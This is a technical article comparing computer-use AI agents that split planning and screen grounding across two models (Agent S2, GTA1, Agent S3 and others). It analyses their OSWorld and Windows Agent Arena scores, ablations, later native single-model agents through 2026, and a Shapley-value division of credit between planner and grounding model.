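| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 34.5% |

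With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as planner and UI-TARS-72B-DPO for visual grounding, Agent S2 did better than either model alone. At 50 steps, it completed about 31 more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with its own computer-use tool. It also scored almost ten points higher than UI-TARS-72B-DPO. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as planner, Agent S2 still scored 33.7%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

Agashe and colleagues highlight a 32.7% relative improvement over Claude at 50 steps. Agent S2's lead over OpenAI's CUA, the strongest single model, was much smaller, at 1.9 percentage points, or about seven tasks.

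The comparison with Claude measures Agent S2 as a whole, not just its grounding model. Agent S2 also had web search, a memory that included practice from OSWorld's starting screens, a Manager that revised its plans, a reflection call after every action, and direct access to spreadsheets. Any of these could account for some of its 8.5-point lead. At 15 steps the lead was larger, at 11.5 points. This may have been because Agent S2 wasted fewer clicks, or because it could fill a spreadsheet column in a single step.

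Agent S2 also did well on Windows. It completed 29.8% of Windows Agent Arena tasks within 15 steps, compared with 19.5% for Navi, the agent Bonatti and colleagues built for that benchmark. Navi received accessibility data as well as screenshots. Agent S2 did far better than Navi on coding tasks (62.5% against 27.3%) but worse on web tasks (16.4% against 27.3%).

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, Agent S2 scored 54.3%, against 46.6% for a version of UI-TARS working alone. Two simpler pairings of GPT-4o with a released grounding model scored 44.0% and 44.8%. Agashe and colleagues turned off the Manager for this test because phone tasks are short, so its replanning cannot explain the result.

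### What each part adds

Agashe and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing one part at a time and running the agent on 65 OSWorld tasks, sampled to cover every category. Each task is therefore worth about 1.5 percentage points.

| Change | Gain at 15 steps | Gain at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Using the mixture of grounding experts | 3.1 points (2 tasks) | 4.6 points (3 tasks) |
| Replanning after every subgoal instead of after failure | 4.6 points (3 tasks) | 6.2 points (4 tasks) |

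The agent completed 20 tasks at 15 steps and 25 at 50 steps with the mixture, compared with 18 and 22 without it. The version without the mixture presumably sent everything to the visual expert, so the difference measures what text recognition and the spreadsheet interface added. Both versions needed UI-TARS, so the difference doesn't measure its contribution.

Differences this small could easily be luck. If the mixture made no real difference and three tasks came out differently by chance, all three would favour the full system one time in eight. For the four tasks gained by replanning, the figure is one in sixteen. Both figures assume that no tasks went the other way, and the evidence is weaker if some did. All four comparisons show a gain, but the 15-step and 50-step tests used the same tasks, so they aren't four independent results.

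In a second test, Agashe and colleagues measured success on single subtasks. They reran the tasks in which the agent had used the textual expert, this time without it, and the share of subtasks that succeeded fell from 70.6% to 65.2%. When they did the same for the structural expert, the share fell from 73.7% to 69.4%. Most subtasks still succeeded without the specialised tool, presumably because the agent found another way, such as clicking on cells one at a time.

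The results on the office tasks also give some support for the mixture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.1% on them and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.6%, although 3.7 did slightly better overall. Agashe and colleagues found that 3.5 had used the textual and structural experts almost twice as often. This is only a correlation between two planners, but it suggests that extra experts help only if the Worker chooses them.

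### Small grounding models against a large general one

Agashe and colleagues tested different models as the visual expert and compared results at 15 steps. They did not remove the visual expert because every task used it, and the agent would not have worked without it. The agent completed more tasks with UI-TARS-7B-DPO or UGround-V1-7B, two released models with about 7 billion parameters each, than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that role. It generally did better with models that were better at locating interface elements.

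This experiment comes closest of any on Agent S2 to isolating the value of a released grounding model, because only the model that located the targets changed. In early 2025, one of the strongest commercial models was worse at locating targets than a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The test still gives little evidence of how large the advantage is on ordinary tasks, since a difference of one or two tasks out of 65 could be due to chance.

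General models have since caught up with the strongest released grounding models on ScreenSpot-Pro, at least without zoom, so the same swap today might favour the general model.

### Why tasks still failed

When Xie, Zhang and colleagues released OSWorld in 2024, they found that the best agent struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how to operate the software. Agashe and colleagues sorted Agent S2's failures on a subset of OSWorld into five types:

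- Planning failures, in which the Manager wrote an inadequate plan.
- Grounding failures, in which an expert returned the wrong coordinates for the description it received.
- Interaction failures, in which the Worker could not operate an element, for lack of knowledge about how it works.
- Navigation failures, in which the Worker could not find an element or page.
- Infeasible tasks, which the agent failed to recognise as impossible.

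Planning failures were now the most common, and grounding failures were relatively rare. Another type of failure exists because OSWorld includes some tasks that nobody can complete, about 8% of the total according to Epoch AI. The agent passes these only by declaring them impossible.

All of these failure types except grounding failures come mostly from the planning model, which serves as both Manager and Worker. Planning and grounding failures can be hard to tell apart, though. If the Worker's description fits several elements and UI-TARS picks the wrong one, the fault lies in the description's wording, but a person sorting the failures could label it as either a planning or a grounding failure.

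More steps helped Agent S2 recover from some errors. Agashe and colleagues examined 29 tasks that it failed with 15 steps and completed with 50. Most often, the agent had tried another route to an element or page, or another way of operating the same element. In other cases, it repaired a mistake from an earlier subgoal. Some of the tasks needed more than 15 steps even without mistakes.

Simular has since moved on to Agent S2.5 and Agent S3. According to Orgo, which provides remote desktops for agents, Anthropic has retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the planner behind the 34.5% score. Downloaded copies of UI-TARS-72B-DPO still work with other planners.

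## Which later agents kept a separate grounding model?

The best-known agents that followed Agent S2 in 2025 kept a separate grounding model but changed the planning. They sampled several plans for each step, dropped the Manager, or wrote code where Agent S2 would have clicked. In 2026, single models that both plan and click overtook those agents on the main desktop benchmark, and there were fewer reasons to use a second model.

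### Eight proposals for every step

GTA1 is the name of both a grounding model and the agent that Savarese and colleagues built around it. The agent often can't undo an action such as submitting a form, so it compares several options before each step.

At each step, the scaffold gets several proposals from the planner at once, eight by default. In a flight search, one proposal might be to click the "From" field and another to scroll down and look for a ticket. A judge, which can be the same model as the planner, receives all the proposals, the user's request and the current screenshot, and picks one proposal. If the chosen action needs a position, the grounding model runs once, on that action's description alone.

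The table shows the share of original OSWorld tasks that GTA1-7B completed with OpenAI's o3 as planner and judge.

| Proposals per step | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| 8 | 43.4% | 45.2% |

Using eight proposals instead of one added 2.1 points (about eight tasks) with 50 steps and 1.8 points (about seven tasks) with 100. Doubling the step budget for a single proposal also added 2.1 points. Gains this small could be partly luck, since Savarese and colleagues give only one score per setting. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark's official results, lists a standard deviation of 1.5 points for another agent, based on ten runs by that agent's developers.

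The method was also tested on UI-TARS-1.5-7B working alone as a native agent, with up to 32 proposals per step. The model did better with 32 proposals and only 15 steps than with one proposal and 100 steps. The 15-step runs also took much less time, because the model generates the proposals in parallel. The gain from the method was largest at 50 steps, since 15 steps are too few for some tasks and 100 give an agent more room to recover from a bad choice without help.

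GTA1's judge compares descriptions before the agent clicks, so it can catch a bad plan but not a misplaced click. To reduce misplaced clicks, Savarese and colleagues have the agent click less. They instruct both o3 and GPT-5 to prefer keyboard shortcuts to clicks, and they require GPT-5 to make every spreadsheet edit through a command that sets cell values directly.

### Agent S3 drops the Manager and writes code

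Simular released Agent S2.5 in August 2025 and Agent S3 two months later. For S2.5, Agashe and colleagues recommended o3 as the planner and UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the grounding model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has about a tenth as many parameters as the grounding model in Agent S2's main tests. With o3, S2.5 completed 56.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) present Agent S3 in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* and measure its changes one at a time. They gave every version GPT-5 as planner and 100 steps, and tested on 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive login. They call the benchmark OSWorld, but their scores appear on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard.

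| Version | Tasks completed | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 74 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the Manager | 57.9% | 41 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35 | 15 minutes |

Removing the Manager added 9.1 points and halved the time. Agent S2 had earlier gained from a Manager that replanned after every subgoal, but that test compared frequent with rare replanning and both versions had a Manager, so the two results need not conflict. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that current models can keep track of a short plan without help, and that a fixed list of subgoals becomes outdated as the screen changes.

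The remaining 4.7 points come mostly from a coding agent. At any step, the Worker can hand a job, such as filtering a file, to a model that writes Python or Bash. The coding model receives the instruction, the screenshot and the output of each program it has already run, including error messages. After at most 20 attempts, it returns control with a summary and a list of things to check on the screen. Each job it finishes replaces a series of clicks that would have needed the grounding model.

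The handover from the coding agent to the Worker sometimes fails. One task was to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". The coding agent made the change, but the Worker failed to confirm it on the screen, decided the code had not worked, and started again with the mouse. An open application may keep showing the old version of a file until someone closes and reopens it.

Agent S3's coding agent is off by default in Simular's software package because it runs arbitrary code on the user's machine. A default installation therefore relies on the grounding model more than the benchmarked version did.

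### Choosing among whole attempts

Agent S3 can also attempt the same task up to ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the machine, and keep the best result. For each attempt, a model compares the screenshots before and after every action and lists what changed. For a click, Agent S3 marks the clicked point on the first screenshot and enlarges the area around it on the second, because an agent may continue as if it had pressed "Save" when the click missed. A judge then receives all the lists together and picks one attempt. Unlike GTA1's judge, it has evidence of where each click landed.

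With ten attempts, GPT-5 rose from 62.6% to 69.9%, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini from 49.8% to 60.2%. Combining five attempts by GPT-5 with five by Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%, slightly above the human score on the original OSWorld. These gains are several times larger than those from GTA1's step-by-step judging, although the planners differ. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the gap arises because judging single steps keeps the agent on its current plan, while separate attempts may take different routes.

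The judge is fairly reliable. On the 159 tasks where GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, it chose a successful one 78.4% of the time according to OSWorld's scripts. The figure rose to 92.8% after the researchers checked by hand the cases that the scripts marked wrong.

Ten attempts cost about $7.20 per task in model fees, at 72 cents each. The method also needs a machine that the scaffold can copy, so it can't be used for tasks like sending a message from someone's real email account.

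The paper does not name the grounding model used for these scores. In the software's documentation, Agashe and colleagues list a grounding model as required and recommend GPT-5 with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They specify the same August 2025 version of GPT-5 that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used, so the GPT-5 runs probably used UI-TARS-1.5-7B for grounding. Neither source shows which model located the targets in the Opus 4.5 runs.

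### Any planner with any grounding model

The pairing is now common enough that a developer can set one up in a line of code. Cua's *Composed Agents* describes a toolkit for building computer-use agents in which the user joins the names of a grounding model and a planner with a plus sign, such as GTA1-7B plus GPT-5. The user can switch planners by changing the name after the plus sign.

The Cua toolkit lists GTA1, UI-TARS-1.5, OpenCUA, Holo 1.5 and InternVL 3.5 as grounding models, most of them in several sizes. A grounding model qualifies if it supports one function, predict_click, which takes a description and returns a point. The toolkit accepts any model that takes images as the planner, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and models that run on the user's own computer.

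UiPath, which sells office automation software, built an agent that pairs GPT-5 as the planner with UI-TARS-1.5 as the grounding model. To check each click, a detector finds the buttons, fields and menus on the screen. If the grounding model's point lies outside all of them, the agent crops a 512 by 512 pixel square around the point and runs the model again on the crop. This happened for about 11% of predictions. The second prediction always differed from the first, but UiPath doesn't report how often it was right.

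UiPath's agent completed 53.6% of tasks within 50 steps. It had no special tools for text selection, spreadsheets or code, so its score depends more on clicking than Agent S3's does. CoAct-1, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues include in their comparison, instead uses an orchestrator to split each task between a GUI agent and a coding agent. It combines OpenAI's native agent CUA with o3 and o4-mini, and scored 59.9% with 100 steps. Lei, Kang and colleagues (2025) also assign separate steps to different models in *InfantAgent-Next*, and report a 7.27% gain over Claude's computer-use tool on OSWorld.

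The planner and the grounding model can both have released weights. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 ten times with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, a released Alibaba model, as its planner. It completed 33.3% of tasks on average, about half of GPT-5's rate in the same scaffold. When the same Qwen model also described and judged the ten attempts, the score rose to 40.9%. If the grounding model was again UI-TARS-1.5-7B, every model in that agent had released weights.

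### Planners that cannot see

A planner has to know what is on the screen before it can describe a target, so a grounding model alone doesn't help a language model that accepts only text. A screen parser solves this by first listing the elements it finds in the whole screenshot, with a label and a position for each. The scaffold then passes the list to the planner as text, the planner picks an entry, and the scaffold clicks at that entry's position. The parser needs only the pixels to make its list, whereas the numbered list in the first Agent S came mostly from accessibility data.

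Microsoft's OmniParser, which Savarese and colleagues used to clean GTA1's training data, is a well-known example. Its second version scored 80.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, against 92.4% for GTA1-7B. The gap comes largely from icons. OmniParser found 88% to 96% of text targets, depending on the device type, but only 60% to 75% of icons and similar controls. Icons are harder because the parser has to work out what a picture such as a funnel means, rather than read a label such as "Save".

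Moondream3, a small vision model, is the parser in Cua's toolkit that can serve a text-only planner. It detects and labels the elements on the latest screenshot, then sends the planner a list of their names. Cua lists OmniParser only for planners that accept images, which also receive the screenshot. A list of names loses much of the layout, such as which of two columns a tick box belongs to, so a text-only planner will probably make mistakes that a planner with the screenshot would avoid.

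A parser still adds more to a text-only planner than a grounding model adds to one that accepts images, because a text-only planner couldn't use a graphical program at all without the parser. The strongest planners now accept screenshots, so fewer agents need to pair a text-only planner with a parser than in 2024.

### Single models take the lead

In mid-2025, composite agents were ahead of native ones. GTA1-7B with o3 completed 45.2% of tasks on the original OSWorld, while OpenAI's native agent based on o3 completed 42.9% with twice the step budget. The lead lasted only a few months. The results below come from Yutori's leaderboard for OSWorld-Verified, and every agent had 100 steps.

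| Date of result | Agent | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Jedi-7B with o3 | Composite | 51.0% |
| October 2025 | GTA1-32B with GPT-5 | Composite | 63.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Native | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, best of ten attempts | Composite | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Native | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B | Native, released weights | 80.4% |
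| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Native | 86.0% |

By October 2025, one native model had matched the best composite that made a single attempt at each task. Five months later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly as well with one attempt per task as Agent S3 had with ten. The native agents in the table worked from screenshots, without accessibility data or a coding tool.

Holo3-35B, a downloadable model from the French developer H Company, beats every composite agent from 2025. A released grounding model therefore adds less than it once did to what people can already run.

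The table doesn't prove that one model is a better design than two. The 2026 models are also a generation ahead of GPT-5 and o3 as planners, and better planning would have raised the composites' scores too. A fair test would compare the same planner with and without a separate grounding model, but the leaderboard has no such pair for the 2026 models.

On Yutori's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a framework that can also run code. The top entry in August 2026, at 90.2%, was Intelligence-Indeed Agent, another framework with a coding tool. Every framework that scored above 70% could run code. The leaderboard has columns for code, accessibility data and multiple attempts, but none for a separate grounding model, so it doesn't show how many of these frameworks still use one.

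### The standing in late 2026

For newer models, attention has moved to OSWorld 2.0. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours and agents an average of about 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 on the first version. One score gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches, and a stricter one counts only tasks in which it reaches all of them. Neither score is comparable with the OSWorld-Verified results.

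Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official table had not been updated since 25 June, so later rankings rely on results that developers published themselves. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.9% partial credit, followed by Simular's agent Sai with 73.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 72.6%. The order of the three is uncertain because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run, and OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline. On the strict score, Fable 5.1 had a clearer lead over Sai, 41.7% to 28.25%.

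GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for OpenAI's previous model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On Agents' Last Exam, a separate test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI lists three general models, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

Sai is the only leading agent whose developer says it still divides the work. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) explains that Sai calls specialist models and interfaces to locate screen elements, reason and check results. But Sai avoids clicking where it can. For a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, it wrote a program that captured the screen, detected the obstacles and pressed the jump key. Sai needed 23 calls to its main model for this task, compared with 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 201 for Claude Opus 4.7.

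### What a second model is still good for

Simular gives cost as its reason for keeping a separate grounding model, since a grounding model has far less input to process than a planner. The saving depends on how the scaffold uses the two models. For example, if an agent fills in ten form fields and plans them one at a time, it calls the planner ten times, and the ten grounding calls are an extra expense. If the planner writes all ten descriptions in one reply, the agent needs one expensive planner call and ten cheap grounding calls.

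Sai uses code to take several actions per turn. Simular reports that it makes about a third fewer model calls than single models and costs less than two-thirds as much as the models it beats. Those savings also come from summarising the history and reusing stored input, so how much the specialist grounding models contribute is unknown. Sai still costs $15.70 per task.

Newer designs save money by giving easy steps to a small model and hard ones to a large model, rather than splitting each step between deciding and locating. Simular's *Our frontier research* (2026) describes LEASH, a small agent with released weights that calls a frontier model only when it is uncertain. LEASH scored 73.66% on OSWorld, which Simular says matches using Claude Opus 5 for every step. Opus 5 has 83.4% on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, so Simular must have tested under different conditions.

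Running a grounding model locally doesn't keep a user's screen private if the planner runs on another company's servers, because that company still receives a screenshot at every step. Users who want privacy need a local planner too, and a released native agent such as Holo3 provides both in one model. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026) reports that users had asked for options that included running entirely on their own devices.

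*MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for phones in which a small local agent does the work and monitors its own progress. The system chooses between this agent and a larger one in the cloud based on how the task is going and how sensitive the data are. This improved the local agent's performance by 33% and cut calls to the cloud model by more than 40%. Both agents plan and click for themselves, so the design keeps data on the device without a separate grounding model.

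Dense professional software is probably the strongest remaining technical reason to keep a separate grounding model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GTA1-7B hit 65.5% of text targets but only 25.2% of icons, and the larger GTA1-32B hit 38.9% of icons. Savarese and colleagues report that their model has trouble selecting the foreground and background colours in GIMP. Newer models have improved but still miss often. The best of Zhou and colleagues' models hits 73.5% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro with zoom, and 49.2% on UI-Vision, another test of desktop software.

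General models have largely caught up on ScreenSpot-Pro, but a company that relies on one engineering program could still train a released grounding model on screenshots of that program and attach it to any planner it chooses. It could train a closed model this way only if the developer offered such training.

The benefit is limited because most failures have other causes. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that about 15% of those verdicts were wrong. Among the genuine failures, errors in planning and in checking results far outnumbered errors in carrying out actions. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of the final result alone, and still found that mistaken clicks were one of the important ways current models fail.

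Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) suggests why such counts may understate the problem. The start-up argues that agents mostly avoid the interface and use a lot of reasoning to work around clicks. When an agent writes a script because it can't reliably operate a program's menus, it never records a missed click. Scripting fails when the software can be controlled only through its screen.

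## How much of an agent's success comes from the planner?

Researchers measure a planner's contribution by replacing it with another planner, keeping the rest of the agent the same, and rerunning the whole benchmark. They can test the grounding model the same way. In the agents of 2025, a newer planner usually raised the score more than a larger grounding model did, but the biggest gains came from adding a grounding model to a planner that couldn't click accurately by itself. The planner's share of an agent's success therefore depends on how accurately the planner clicks without help and on what the researcher compares it with.

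### Two planners and two grounding models

Savarese and colleagues ran the GTA1 agent with every combination of two planners and two sizes of grounding model, allowing 100 steps per task.

| Planner | Grounding model | OSWorld-Verified | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | 61.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | 63.4% | 50.6% |

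On OSWorld-Verified, replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner added 7.9 percentage points with GTA1-7B as the grounding model and 8.0 with GTA1-32B, or about 29 of the 369 tasks. Replacing GTA1-7B with GTA1-32B added 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5, or about nine tasks.

Each score comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be luck. Yutori reported a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5. If GTA1's scores vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The 8-point difference from the planner is almost four times that. The 2.3-point gain from the grounding model is about the same size, although the gain appeared with both planners.

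GTA1-32B is clearly better than GTA1-7B at single clicks, hitting 63.6% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro against 50.1%. Much of that advantage disappears in whole tasks, probably because an agent can retry a missed click or use a keyboard shortcut, and because ordinary desktop screens are easier than ScreenSpot-Pro's. Xie and colleagues found the same with the two sizes of Jedi. With GPT-4o as planner and 15 steps, Jedi-3B completed 22.4% of the original OSWorld tasks and Jedi-7B 22.7%, averaged over four runs.

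GPT-5's 8-point gain over o3 reflects more than better planning. GPT-5 also replaced o3 as the judge that picks among eight proposals at each step. This change probably explains little of the gain, since sampling and judging together had added only about two points to the o3 agent. Different instructions may matter more, because only GPT-5 was told to make every spreadsheet edit through a command.

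The pattern does not hold on Windows Agent Arena. The benchmark has 154 tasks, so the four scores in the table correspond to about 74, 79, 76 and 78 completed tasks. Switching the planner from o3 to GPT-5 added two completed tasks with GTA1-7B and removed one with GTA1-32B. Replacing GTA1-7B with GTA1-32B added five with o3 and two with GPT-5.

The order of these four results means little, because one or two tasks can easily change from pass to fail or back in a rerun. When Xie and colleagues ran Jedi-7B with GPT-4o four times on this benchmark, the standard deviation was 0.8 points, or about one task. But an 8-point gain from GPT-5 would have been 12 tasks, which is probably too many for chance to hide, so GPT-5's advantage over o3 apparently did not carry over to Windows. Perhaps most of the remaining tasks were beyond both planners, because the software was unfamiliar or the tasks were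 faulty.

### Three planners in Agent S2

Agashe and colleagues ran Agent S2 with each of three planners, keeping the same three grounding experts. The table gives the scores on the original OSWorld and, for comparison, the score of UI-TARS-72B-DPO, Agent S2's visual grounding model, on its own.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| Agent S2 with GPT-4o | 21.1% | 26.6% |
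| Agent S2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 34.5% |

At 50 steps, Agent S2 completed about 29 more tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as planner than with GPT-4o, but only about three more than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o, it did slightly worse at 15 steps than its grounding model, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, did alone, and only two points better at 50. Using GPT-4o as planner therefore gained almost nothing over letting UI-TARS-72B-DPO plan for itself, even though Agent S2 also added web search, memory and extra grounding experts.

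The planner's effect also varied with the kind of software. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised success from 30.7% to 49.7% on everyday programs (the Chrome browser, the VLC media player and the Thunderbird mail program), but only from 14.9% to 18.2% on tasks that span several programs. On tasks in the operating system itself, success was 50.0% with either planner.

GPT-4o seems to have limited its agents to scores near 22% at 15 steps once their grounding was good enough. A simple agent with GPT-4o as planner and Jedi-7B for grounding completed 22.7% of tasks at 15 steps and 25.0% at 50. Agent S2 had similar scores with GPT-4o, although its grounding model was ten times as large and its scaffold far more elaborate. Weaker grounding models did lower GPT-4o's score at 15 steps, to 15.2% with Aria-UI and 17.0% with Aguvis-72B.

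### Adding a grounding model to a planner

Xie and colleagues' preprint reports that adding Jedi-7B to a GPT-4o planner raised the score on OSWorld from 5% to 27%. The abstract of their conference version reports a rise from 23% to 51%. It does not name the planner, but the numbers match the leaderboard's entries for o3.

The pairs aren't directly comparable with each other, because GPT-4o's scores are on the original OSWorld and o3's are on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which the abstract calls OSWorld. The leaderboard also lists GPT-4o with Jedi-7B on OSWorld-Verified, which allows a fair comparison.

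| Agent, on OSWorld-Verified | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

When both planners used the grounding model Jedi-7B and had 100 steps, o3 scored 21.7 points higher than GPT-4o, a difference of about 80 tasks. Adding Jedi-7B to o3 made a larger difference, raising its score by 28.0 points. GPT-4o with Jedi-7B also beat o3 alone at every step budget, even though o3 is the stronger planner.

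The grounding model's advantage with o3 was about 33 points at 15 and 50 steps but fell to 28 at 100. With more steps, o3 alone can sometimes recover from its own misses. GPT-4o with Jedi-7B improved by only 2.5 points between 15 and 100 steps, which suggests that its failures came from poor planning rather than too few steps.

On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o rose from 9.4% alone to 33.7% with Jedi-7B. That is a gain of about 37 tasks.

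A grounding model helps only where the planner already knows the next step. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this by keeping GPT-4o as the planner and changing only the grounding model on a benchmark of 416 desktop tasks. The benchmark sorts tasks by how much the agent must work out for itself. At level 1, the user spells out each operation. At level 2, the user states a goal and nothing unexpected happens. Level 3 adds surprises, such as pop-ups, and level 4 requires the agent to coordinate work across several programs.

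| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis-7B | 4.0% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o with UGround-7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o with OS-Atlas-7B | 8.0% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

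GPT-4o's overall score was six times as high with GUI-Actor-7B, and all the gain came at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, every version of the agent completed about two of the 115 tasks, and at level 4 none completed any of the 42. Level 1 has 25 tasks, so the differences there among the three weaker grounding models are only one to three tasks.

An agent needs both the planner and the grounding model, and the weaker of the two tends to limit its success. This is why the same grounding model can look almost worthless in one experiment and decisive in another.

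### Dividing the credit for one score

Some researchers want a single number for each part of an agent. A common method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. *Who Gets the Reward &amp; Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule in cooperative games. "Fair" has a precise meaning here:

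- The shares add up to the total.
- Members who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the group plays two games, each member's share of the combined winnings is the sum of its shares in the two.

Agent S2.5's developers recommend pairing o3 with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and both models have also been tested alone on OSWorld-Verified. With 100 steps, o3 alone completed 23.0% of the tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone completed 27.4%, and Agent S2.5 completed 56.0%.

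Suppose o3 comes first. It contributes 23.0 points, and UI-TARS then adds the remaining 33.0. If UI-TARS comes first, it contributes 27.4 points and o3 adds 28.6. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the Shapley value averages them:

planner: ½ × [23.0 + (56.0 − 27.4)] = 25.8 points

grounding model: ½ × [27.4 + (56.0 − 23.0)] = 30.2 points

The planner accounts for 46% of the pair's score and the grounding model for 54%. The two models' solo scores add up to 50.4, and the pair scores 5.6 points higher. The split credits each model with its solo score plus half of those 5.6 points.

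The split changes with the step budget, even though the two models stay the same.

| Step budget | o3 alone | UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | Agent S2.5 | Planner's points | Grounding model's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 24.5% | 39.0% | 11.8 | 27.2 |
| 50 | 17.2% | 27.3% | 54.2% | 22.1 | 32.1 |
| 100 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 56.0% | 25.8 | 30.2 |

The planner's share of the score rises from 30% at 15 steps to 46% at 100 steps, mostly because o3 alone scores higher with more steps while UI-TARS alone does not.

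A bigger problem is that the solo scores do not separate planning from grounding. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a native agent, so its 27.4% includes its own planning, which Agent S2.5 never uses. A model that only turns descriptions into points would score zero by itself. With that solo score, the same formula gives the planner 39.5 points and the grounding model 16.5, which raises the planner's share from under half to 71% without any change to Agent S2.5. o3's solo score has the opposite flaw, since it reflects o3's poor clicking as well as its planning.

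The calculation also credits the two models with whatever Agent S2.5's scaffold added, because neither had that scaffold when it ran alone. We can roughly estimate the scaffold's contribution by comparing Agent S2.5 with o3 with Jedi-7B, which scored 51.0%. Jedi-7B is about as good as UI-TARS-1.5-7B at locating elements from clear descriptions, and Xie and colleagues describe their agent as having no specialised architecture. On that comparison, Agent S2.5's scaffold adds about five points.

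Treating the scaffold as a third member of the group would settle the matter, but that requires scores nobody has published, such as the score for o3 doing its own clicking inside Agent S2.5. If the scaffold adds its five points only when both models are present, the shares are about 25 points for o3, 29 for UI-TARS and 2 for the scaffold. Removing the scaffold would lower the score by five points, but its share is about two because the method divides a joint gain equally among the three parts that produce it.

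*Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the Shapley value more thoroughly in CapaBench, a benchmark of over 1,500 entries across several domains. It divides an agent into four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A full calculation needs a score for each of 16 combinations, so it takes far more testing than comparing two finished agents. The paper reports that combining modules with high Shapley values led to predictable gains, which is useful to a developer who can upgrade only one module.

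The GTA1 experiment suits this approach better than Agent S2.5 does, because Savarese and colleagues tested all four combinations of planner and grounding model in one scaffold, so no model has to work alone. Upgrading both models raised the agent's score on OSWorld-Verified from 53.1% to 63.4%, a gain of 10.3 points to divide between them. Averaging over the two orders of upgrading gives 7.95 points to GPT-5 and 2.35 to GTA1-32B, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the planner. This is a share of the improvement, not of the whole score, since neither planner would have come close to 53% without a grounding model.

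### One released model, better planners

The weights of UI-TARS-1.5-7B have not changed since ByteDance released them, so agents that use it show how far a fixed grounding model can go as the models around it improve. The agents below were all limited to 100 steps on OSWorld-Verified. Agent S2.5 and the GPT-5 versions of Agent S3 probably used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but it is unclear which grounding model was used in the two rows with Claude Opus 4.5.

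| Agent | Planner | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | itself | 1 | 27.4% |
| Agent S2.5 | o3 | 1 | 56.0% |
| Agent S2.5 | GPT-5 | 1 | 58.4% |
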